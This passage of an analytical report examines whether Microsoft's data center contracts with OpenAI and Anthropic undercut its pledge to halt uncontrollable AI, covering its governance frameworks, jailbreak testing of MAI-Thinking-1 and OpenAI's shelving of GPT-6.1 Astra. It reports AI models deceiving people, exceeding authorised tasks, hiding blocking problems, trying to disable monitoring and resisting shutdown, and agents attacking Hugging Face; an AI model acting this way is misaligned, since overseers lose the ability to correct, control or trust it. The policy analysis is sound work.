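| Contracted revenue | June 2026 | About 37% (estimated above) |
| Total revenue | Fiscal 2026 | 7% |
| Total revenue | July to September 2026 | 11% |
| Cloud revenue | Fiscal 2026 | Up to 11% |
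| Cloud revenue | July to September 2026 | Up to 16% |
| AI revenue | Fiscal 2026 | Around 70% |

Hood said that nearly 90% of cloud revenue came from outside the frontier model companies. That was accurate for fiscal 2026 but may already be out of date. One quarter later, the share from other customers could have been as low as 84%, before subtracting whatever Anthropic paid.

OpenAI matters even more to Azure's growth, which investors watch closely. Azure's revenue in July to September was about $10.8 billion higher than a year earlier. Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI averaged $6 billion a quarter in fiscal 2026 and was probably lower than that in the first quarter. OpenAI's payments therefore probably rose by at least $4 billion, which would be more than a third of Azure's growth if Microsoft counts all of them as Azure revenue.

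Microsoft as a whole could do without OpenAI, but its AI business would be far smaller. If Corden's 70% figure is roughly right, all of Microsoft's other AI customers together brought in about $10 billion in fiscal 2026, which is small compared with the cost of the data centers.

### Getting paid without building a frontier model

The contracts make it cheaper for Microsoft to keep Suleyman's pledge, because the labs are ready buyers for any chips that a halt would free. Microsoft could also keep using OpenAI's models in Copilot, because its license to OpenAI's models and products runs until 2032. Since April, it has not had to share revenue with OpenAI when it resells OpenAI's products, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026).

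But renting out the freed chips would weaken the halt as a safety measure. Microsoft would have stopped its own dangerous model, and the lab that rented the chips might use them to train a similar one. The chip shortage makes the pledge affordable, but it also makes it likely that someone else will use the chips for frontier work.

Anthropic's contract also protects Microsoft because Anthropic would still owe it the money if Anthropic paused training for safety reasons. Anthropic, which has fewer other sources of income than Microsoft, would bear the cost of the idle chips. The contract therefore shifts some of the pressure to keep racing from Microsoft to Anthropic.

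This protection doesn't last as long as Microsoft's obligations. Anthropic's commitment ends in 2033, while some of Microsoft's leases could run into the 2050s. The contracts may cover the cost of one or two generations of chips, but Microsoft will need new customers, or new contracts with the same labs, to pay for the buildings.

### The duty to deliver

The $250 billion contract also leaves Microsoft less free to decline OpenAI's work, because Microsoft has agreed to supply a very large amount of computing. In early 2025 it could turn down OpenAI's training work, and TD Cowen believed it did.

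At the September rate of $10 billion a quarter, OpenAI would take a little over six years to use up the estimated $254 billion. Azure earns an average of $11 billion a year per gigawatt, so serving OpenAI at $40 billion a year would take about 3.6 gigawatts, nearly as much as Microsoft now builds in a year. The capacity needed is probably lower, because some of the $10 billion is revenue share and AI capacity probably earns more than the Azure average. Even so, if OpenAI's needs kept growing, Microsoft could not stop building for long without risking a breach of contract.

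Microsoft may have some flexibility over timing. It states in its annual report that it may change how it allocates capacity as it manages shortages, and that its partners may change what they buy. It warns that companies supplying it with AI technology are also major Azure customers, whose expected use may come late, be smaller than planned or never happen.

### Whether OpenAI can pay

OpenAI spends far more than it earns. In July to September 2026 it took in about $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI in the same quarter was also $10 billion. The two companies may count some payments differently, but OpenAI seems to have owed Microsoft about as much as it earned from all its customers,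 so it had to pay salaries and other suppliers with investors' money.

OpenAI's plans require much more of that money. The company told investors in February that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030, according to a CNBC report relayed by the news aggregator AskFuzz. Spread over five years, that would be $120 billion a year, more than twice its annualized revenue in late November. AskFuzz also reports that OpenAI has filed confidentially for a stock market listing and is discussing up to $250 billion of financial support from Nvidia for a data center in Ohio.

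Investors accept OpenAI's large losses because they expect its models to become much more capable and profitable. If progress stalled, they would probably provide less money, and OpenAI would struggle to pay for the computing it has ordered. A large part of Microsoft's contracted revenue therefore depends on continued advances in AI. This is some of the strongest evidence for the capability claim, although the advances need not come from Microsoft.

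A coordinated slowdown might have a different effect, since Hsiao thinks it could ease the labs' finances. But OpenAI's current revenue would barely cover its payments to Microsoft, so unless its sales kept growing, OpenAI would probably have to renegotiate its $250 billion commitment.

Microsoft would lose much less than $250 billion if OpenAI stopped paying, because it supplies the computing gradually and could stop. Prior reports that OpenAI owed Microsoft $6.0 billion at the end of June, equal to about three months of average payments. If Microsoft never collected that money, immediately found other customers for half of OpenAI's capacity and left the other half idle for a year, it would lose the $6 billion plus $20 billion in revenue at the September rate. Microsoft could survive that $26 billion loss, which equals 14% of its fiscal 2026 cash from operations.

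The example may be too optimistic about new customers, because OpenAI is most likely to fail in a general slump, when other customers would also be cutting back.

Some of the money is also circular, since Microsoft has invested in both labs and sells computing to both. But its investments are too small to explain most of the labs' purchases. CentrumXP reports that Microsoft had provided $11.9 billion of the $13 billion it promised OpenAI, which is less than half of what it earned from OpenAI in fiscal 2026 alone. Its investment of up to $5 billion in Anthropic is about a ninth of what Anthropic has promised to pay. The labs depend much more on other investors and their own customers.

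### How the October 2025 agreement freed both companies

Under the October agreement, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing work. In return, it became free to pursue AGI "alone or in partnership with third parties". If it used OpenAI's technology to build AGI before anyone had declared that AGI existed, it would have to stay below a limit on computing power. That limit was well above the size of the systems then used to train the leading models, so it probably restricted Microsoft very little at first.

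OpenAI became freer to use other cloud providers. Before the April amendment, Microsoft and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that OpenAI could commit to more computing from other suppliers, including through Stargate, its large data center project. Microsoft still had the exclusive right to host some forms of access to OpenAI's models, but it gave that up in April, and OpenAI can now offer all its products on any cloud.

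The April amendment also changed what Microsoft gains from OpenAI's progress. Under the October terms, OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft only until an independent panel verified that it had achieved AGI. Rebecca Wettemann, an analyst at the research firm Valoir, saw this kind of uncertainty as a risk, saying that a lot depended on "who gets to decide when we actually get there" (SiliconANGLE, *Microsoft’s stock falls on AI spending concerns*, 2025). OpenAI will now pay the same percentage until 2030, up to a total cap, and Directions on Microsoft (2026) points out that the payments no longer depend on whether it achieves AGI.

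Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue therefore no longer stops if OpenAI reaches AGI, and the percentage doesn't increase either. Microsoft would still benefit from better models, because they would increase OpenAI's sales and the value of Microsoft's stake, which was about 27% in October 2025.

The freedom to pursue AGI alone has made Microsoft less dependent on OpenAI, but it has also led Microsoft to compete in the AGI race itself. Microsoft will have more reason to compete as its license to OpenAI's models nears expiration in 2032.

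Microsoft and OpenAI revised their terms in January 2025, October 2025 and April 2026, and each time both gave up something they had previously insisted on. The $250 billion commitment may therefore be less fixed than it looks, and a future revision could also add safety conditions.

### Hosting a model that Microsoft would refuse to build

Suleyman's pledge does not cover models that Microsoft hosts for other companies, so OpenAI could be training a frontier model at Fairwater that Microsoft would have to abandon if the model were Microsoft's own. If the reason for containment is that an escaped system would endanger everyone, it shouldn't matter which company owns the model.

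A defender of the pledge could reply that a cloud company cannot judge its customers' models. Microsoft can see how much power and how many chips a customer uses, but it may not know what the customer's safety tests found. In its annual report, Microsoft acknowledges that it has "limited ability to control or influence third parties" with whom it has arrangements. It also reports that it is rapidly expanding its business of hosting other companies' services.

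This is a good reason not to promise that every hosted model is safe, but a weaker one for having no policy on frontier training, since only a handful of customers do it on a very large scale. Microsoft could require those customers to report failed containment tests and pause training until an outside expert has reviewed the failed tests.

The terms Microsoft has published for its deals with the two labs include no such requirement and no right for Microsoft to suspend service because a model is dangerous. The October 2025 announcement mentions safety once, where it extends Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models beyond AGI "with appropriate safety guardrails". The phrase applies to Microsoft's use of OpenAI's technology, and Microsoft did not explain what the guardrails would be.

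The April 2026 terms contain the closest thing Microsoft has to a right of refusal. OpenAI's products will appear first on Azure "unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". This seems to require both that Microsoft cannot support a product and that it chooses not to. The clause appears to be about technical requirements. Even if Microsoft could use it to turn away an unsafe product, OpenAI would be free to release the product on another cloud.

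The full contracts are private and may contain other terms. Cloud companies normally keep the right to suspend customers who break their acceptable use rules. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for an important customer, a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, explained that the company does not allow its technology to be used for mass surveillance of civilians. The decision shows that Microsoft will sometimes give up business on principle, but it concerned how a customer was using ordinary services, and the revenue at stake was presumably tiny compared with the revenue from OpenAI.

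A government order would be an easier way out of these contracts, because contracts usually excuse a supplier from doing what the law forbids. Microsoft warns in its annual report that governments may restrict the development or availability of advanced models on safety grounds. Such an order would probably apply to other cloud companies too, so Microsoft would not lose the customer to a rival.

If Microsoft acted alone, suspending OpenAI would cost it about $10 billion in revenue each quarter. That is $40 billion a year, more than the annual rate of $37 billion that its whole AI business was bringing in early in 2026. Suspending Anthropic would cost about $1.7 billion a quarter. In either case, Microsoft might also have to pay damages, and the lab could cancel the rest of its contract.

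How much such a suspension would slow the lab depends on what other computing it has. Anthropic's $44.9 billion commitment to Microsoft is only about a ninth or less of the computing it has ordered, compared with agreements worth up to $517 billion. OpenAI relies on Microsoft more heavily and would find it hard to replace several gigawatts during a shortage. Microsoft could probably delay OpenAI's work by months, and would have the greatest effect when other cloud companies had no spare capacity.

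## Whether the doctrine has ever held back a model or a dollar

Microsoft has written rules for its own models, and the oldest of these rules includes a promise to pause. But it has published no rule for halting a dangerous model that a customer trains in its data centers.

### A pause clause older than the pledge

Microsoft published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in February 2025, nine months before Suleyman's essay. It grew out of voluntary commitments that Microsoft and fifteen other AI companies made in May 2024. Under the framework, Microsoft checks its most advanced models for three abilities: helping someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, helping someone carry out destructive cyberattacks, and doing expert-level work autonomously, including AI research.

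Microsoft first tests a model's general abilities, such as reasoning, planning and software engineering, both during training and before release. If the results suggest that the model is at the frontier, Microsoft then tests it for the dangerous abilities and rates each one as a low, medium, high or critical risk. For autonomy, a model is a medium risk if it can complete a few hours of software work on its own, a high risk if it can do several days' worth of general work, and a critical risk if it can automate AI research cheaply.

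Microsoft may release a low-risk or medium-risk model with its usual safeguards. If a model is rated high or critical, Microsoft has to add safeguards until the rating falls to medium or below, so even a critical rating does not stop a model by itself. Microsoft promises to "pause development and deployment" only if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce, and it can resume once its methods have improved. It repeated the promise in a filing for the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Microsoft already had this written rule for pausing during the lease pullbacks of spring 2025, although the rule covers models, not data centers.

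The executive officers responsible for Microsoft's AI governance program, "or their delegates", make the final decision on a release. They receive the test results and a recommendation, which must include a case that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Microsoft does not name the officers in the framework or explain who would order a pause during training. It does provide for internal audit and board oversight.

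Microsoft revised the framework a year later, mainly to match new laws in the European Union, California and New York. The table compares the first version with Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026).

| | February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities tracked | Weapons, cyberattacks, autonomy | The same, plus loss of control and harmful manipulation |
| Models tested | Those Microsoft expects to be at the frontier, and any whose main training takes more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations | Those that the new laws on frontier models cover, and those Microsoft has heavily retrained |
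| Full assessment repeated | At least every six months | When a released model's risks change materially |
| Framework reviewed | Every six months | At least every twelve months |
| Who approves a release | Executive officers or their delegates | The same |
| Promise to pause | Yes | The same |

The addition that matters most for the doctrine is loss of control, which Microsoft defines as a model's ability to undermine human control so that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut it down. Microsoft has set no risk levels for this ability, and says it is still researching how to test for it and how much risk to accept. Suleyman's pledge to stop is about this same danger, but without risk levels the framework doesn't define when Microsoft would have to stop.

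Microsoft also removed a reference to automated monitoring of a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The edit may be minor, but this reasoning is one of the few places where staff might notice a model planning to evade them.

Such gaps are common in the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined the frameworks of twelve companies and found a lot of discretionary wording and details left for later. It concluded that the frameworks may be better suited to internal risk management than to holding companies to account. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors, a measure the paper describes as a protection against commercial pressure.

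California's law gives such promises some legal force. It requires large developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. That is tiny compared with the billions of dollars Microsoft could lose by halting a single model.

### A code of conduct for future models

On 14 September 2026 Microsoft published a 37-page draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for public comment. Suleyman called it a constitution of sorts for the company's future models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). Microsoft intends the code to guide development in 2027 and beyond, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). The code therefore can't have held back any model released so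 far.

The draft requires models to let people interrupt, correct or shut them down, and forbids them to hide their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). These rules are specific enough to test. If a model evaded shutdown in a test, it would have broken the rules, and Microsoft would have to retrain, restrict or abandon it.

Microsoft is also prepared to make its models less general and less autonomous to keep them under control, according to Huxiu's *微软开始强调“人类控制权”* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site. That would be a real sacrifice, but the article also interprets the code as a business strategy. Banks and hospitals won't let an AI agent act for them without limits on its permissions, records of its actions and a way to stop it, and Microsoft wants to supply all three. In October Nadella published seven rules for companies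 that run AI models, including an emergency brake for models that may be compromised (Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*).

The commercial motive probably makes the doctrine more durable, because Microsoft has a reason to keep to it even if Suleyman leaves. It also makes the doctrine harder to test. As long as control helps sell AI, Microsoft's support for it doesn't show what the company would do if control reduced sales.

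### The models Microsoft has released

The table below shows Microsoft's main in-house models of 2025 and 2026. The June 2026 list comes from Gizmodo's *Microsoft Is Exploiting Legal Fears to Sell Its Powerful New AI Model*, and most of the last row comes from Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026).

| When | Models | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | MAI-Voice-1, MAI-1-preview | Speech; general text |
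| October 2025 | MAI-Image-1 | Images |
| First half of 2026 | MAI-Image-2 | Images |
| June 2026 | MAI-Thinking-1 | General reasoning and coding |
| June 2026 | MAI-Code-1-Flash, MAI-Image-2.5, MAI-Voice-2, MAI-Transcribe-1.5 | Coding; images; speech; transcription |
| Since June 2026 | MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, MAI-Image-2.6, MAI-Transcribe-2 | Security; coding; images; transcription |

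Most of these models are a poor test of a promise about systems that escape human control. An image generator, for example, won't resist being switched off. It can produce harmful pictures, though, and Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* includes a case study on how the company prevents this in MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2.

MAI-Thinking-1 is the most relevant model because it can reason, write code and use software tools. Microsoft AI's technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), describes more than 2,170 scenarios in which testers tried over several turns of conversation to make the model break its rules. Microsoft also tried about 9,500 jailbreaks, prompts meant to trick a model into giving harmful answers. The simplest kind worked 4.4% of the time and the most adaptive kind 26.8%, similar to the rates for two of Anthropic's models. Microsoft retrained the model when testers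 found weaknesses, and the success rate of attacks fell by about 22% across the company's priority categories.

Almost all of this concerns people misusing the model rather than the model escaping control. The internal testers did not cover its use of tools, although a model would need tools to act outside a conversation. Microsoft states that structured tests for dangerous capabilities were "out of scope for this release". The sections on safety evaluation and red teaming (deliberate attempts to break the model) give no risk rating under the framework and describe no test of whether the model would resist shutdown.

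The amount of training may explain why. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token of training text. Parameters are a model's adjustable numbers, and MAI-Thinking-1 uses about 35 billion of its trillion for any one token. Microsoft trained it on 33.55 trillion tokens before the reinforcement learning stage:

6 × 35 billion × 33.55 trillion ≈ 7 × 10²⁴ operations

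That is about a fourteenth of the 10²⁶ threshold in California's law and in Microsoft's 2025 framework. It is also below 10²⁵, the threshold at which EU law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. Reinforcement learning added an unknown amount, which could have taken the total past the EU's threshold. If the total stayed below it, Microsoft probably had no duty under its own framework to test MAI-Thinking-1 for dangerous abilities.

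Skipping the tests was probably reasonable for this model. It solved 52.8% of the problems in SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, when other companies were already selling stronger models. But the 2026 framework relies on legal definitions based largely on computing power, and Microsoft dropped the earlier rule that covered any model it expected to be at the frontier. If Nadella gets the cheap, near-frontier models he wants, one of them could be quite dangerous and still fall below the thresholds.

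MAI-Thinking-1 is also a general model, although Suleyman prefers specialised systems. Microsoft trained separate specialist models for science and mathematics, for coding and tool use, and for helpfulness and safety, then combined them into one. This doesn't break a promise, because his argument was about superintelligence, which MAI-Thinking-1 is not. But the doctrine evidently did not stop Microsoft from building the kind of general model he considers harder to contain.

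Microsoft does not appear to have announced that it delayed, restricted or cancelled any of these models for safety reasons, though outsiders might not hear about it if it had. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* states that the company strengthened its pre-release reviews this year, and such reviews could delay a model.

Two earlier cases support opposite conclusions. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers presented VASA-1, which turns a photograph and a voice recording into a realistic video of a person talking. They said they would not release it until they were certain that people would use it responsibly. This shows that Microsoft can withhold a model, but VASA-1 was a research project with no customers waiting for it.

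In late 2022, Microsoft tested a version of Bing with an early form of GPT-4 in India before a safety board it shared with OpenAI had reviewed the test. When The New York Times reported this in June 2024, Microsoft first denied it, then confirmed it. This is the closest known case of Microsoft bypassing a safety check on a frontier model. The test was small and came before most of the current data center spending. Microsoft was hurrying to challenge Google in search at the time, so competition explains the case better than capital spending does.

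### What Microsoft said about calls to slow down

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slowdown so that safety work could keep up. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon supported him, as did Elon Musk.

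Nadella replied to Amodei the next day. In a post quoted in Free Press Journal's *If The AI We Build Is Not Helping Humanity*, he wrote that AI that was not under human control was "not worth pursuing". He welcomed "deliberate pacing" to get alignment right, and supported embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside an AI company and check its safety practices. He added that a handful of companies should not control the process. Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had already backed a slower pace, according to ANI's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Backs AI Evaluators Amid ‘Slowdown’ Debate* (2026).

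According to IT之家's *微软CEO纳德拉发布警告* (2026), Nadella told staff in a memo on 14 September to take as much time as rising risks required, because otherwise Microsoft would lose its licence to operate. He compared this pacing to the research and testing that any product goes through before release. He also discussed how to win local communities' permission for more data centers. He evidently saw no conflict between developing AI carefully and building data centers quickly.

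In an interview the same day, Suleyman called for AI companies to coordinate, which he said "means disclosing how capable your models are to responsible third parties" (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief*). He declined to say whether Microsoft would join a safety pact, and listed obstacles to embedded evaluators, such as finding a neutral organisation and agreeing on what the evaluators would do. His call for disclosure is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's report on MAI-Thinking-1, published three months earlier without any dangerous-capability tests.

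In press reports of these statements, neither man mentioned the employees' letter or promised to host evaluators by a certain date, slow a training run or spend less. The doctrine has not visibly reduced Microsoft's spending. Six weeks after these statements, Hood forecast higher capex for the next quarter, and the only shortfall she reported came from late suppliers.

Microsoft also had little to lose by supporting a slowdown. In a second essay in November, Amodei proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Microsoft does not seem to have said whether it would accept this. If its models are three to six months behind the leaders, a 90-day wait that applied only to the leaders would let it close at least half the gap while still renting them computing power. Nadella may well be sincere, but his support doesn't show that Microsoft would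 accept a pause that hurt it more than its rivals.

### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI provides a better test because it gave up a planned release. In late September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had meant to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relays a report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

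OpenAI is under much more financial pressure than Microsoft. Its $250 billion commitment to Azure alone is about six times its annualized July to September revenue, whereas all of Microsoft's contractual obligations come to about 2.2 times its annual revenue. OpenAI also depends on investors' money. If heavy commitments made it impossible to withhold a model, OpenAI would be expected to have released this one.

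So data center commitments don't always override a company's safety doctrine. A company with heavy commitments can refuse to release a finished model that fails its tests, even when it has announced no replacement. Microsoft could probably do the same, since it has profits from other products.

But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, only about seven weeks after the news that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The shelved model had been due in October, so customers waited just two to six weeks longer than planned. OpenAI was taking in about $770 million a week. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have raised that by 5%, the delay cost about $80 million to $230 million, which is small compared with OpenAI's quarterly losses.

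OpenAI also kept selling its existing models and developing new ones, so it still had plenty of use for its rented chips. Suleyman's pledge covers development as well as release, and OpenAI has not shown that a company with large data center commitments can halt development for a year.

Its motives were probably also mixed. Businesses don't want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, so a cautious product manager might have made the same decision. Releasing the model in October would also have been unusually awkward, because OpenAI's agents had recently attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and Altman had just endorsed a slower pace.

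The replacement was not clearly safer than what OpenAI already sold. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. They took fewer improper actions in simulated office work, but in two tests they more often failed to mention problems that had blocked them. The delay seems to have prevented a decline in safety without improving it much.

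### Why the absence of a halt is weak evidence

Microsoft has never announced a halt like OpenAI's. A critic could take this as proof that the doctrine is empty, and a defender could reply that Microsoft has had no reason to halt. Which reading is more plausible depends on how likely it is that a Microsoft model has ever met the stopping condition.

Suppose a company that is free to stop would stop in 90% of the cases where its rule required it, a locked-in company would stop in only 10%, and there is a 2% chance that any Microsoft model so far has met the rule's condition for stopping. Then the chance of seeing no halt is 98.2% if Microsoft is free and 99.8% if it is locked in. Someone who first thought the two equally likely should now put the chance of lock-in at 50.4%, barely higher than before.

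If there were a 50% chance that a model had met the condition, the absence of a halt would be stronger evidence of lock-in. The chance of no halt would be 55% for a free company and 95% for a locked-in one, which would raise the estimate of lock-in to 63%. But Microsoft's models have trailed the frontier and most are narrow, so the lower chance in the first case is much closer to the truth.

The low figure assumes that Microsoft would have recognized a dangerous model. A company can avoid meeting its stopping condition by not testing for it. Microsoft has no published test for loss of control, and it left dangerous-capability tests out of its most capable model's release. That matters little for MAI-Thinking-1. But if Microsoft released a frontier model the same way, its failure to halt would count against the doctrine, because it would have chosen not to test for the danger.

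### What would count as a binding rule

The doctrine can be judged before a crisis by checking whether Microsoft has made a halt easier to order and harder to avoid.

The most useful change would be for Microsoft to publish a threshold for loss of control. It could commit, for example, to end a training run if the model still tried to disable its monitoring after two rounds of corrective training. Any such number would be somewhat arbitrary, and engineers might train the model to pass the test without making it safer. But outsiders could tell whether Microsoft had followed its rule, which they cannot do with Suleyman's pledge.

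Someone outside the commercial chain of command would also have to apply the threshold. Suleyman is responsible both for building Microsoft's models and for the pledge to stop them. The officers in the framework may be more independent, but Microsoft would have to name them, give them authority over training as well as release, and make sure their pay didn't depend on AI sales. Their power to delegate is a weakness, because a delegate might have less standing to refuse a popular product.

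Microsoft could also set aside money for idle capacity. It trained the base model for MAI-Thinking-1 on about 8,000 chips. At an assumed rental price of $4 per chip per hour, leaving them all unused during a 90-day safety review would cost about $69 million. If a training run filled the whole Atlanta Fairwater site, leaving the site idle for the same period would cost about $1.7 billion at Azure's average revenue per gigawatt. That is less than 1% of a year's cash from operations. With the money already in the budget, a manager who ordered a review would not have to explain an unexpected loss to investors, and Microsoft would not have to rent the chips to another lab in the meantime.
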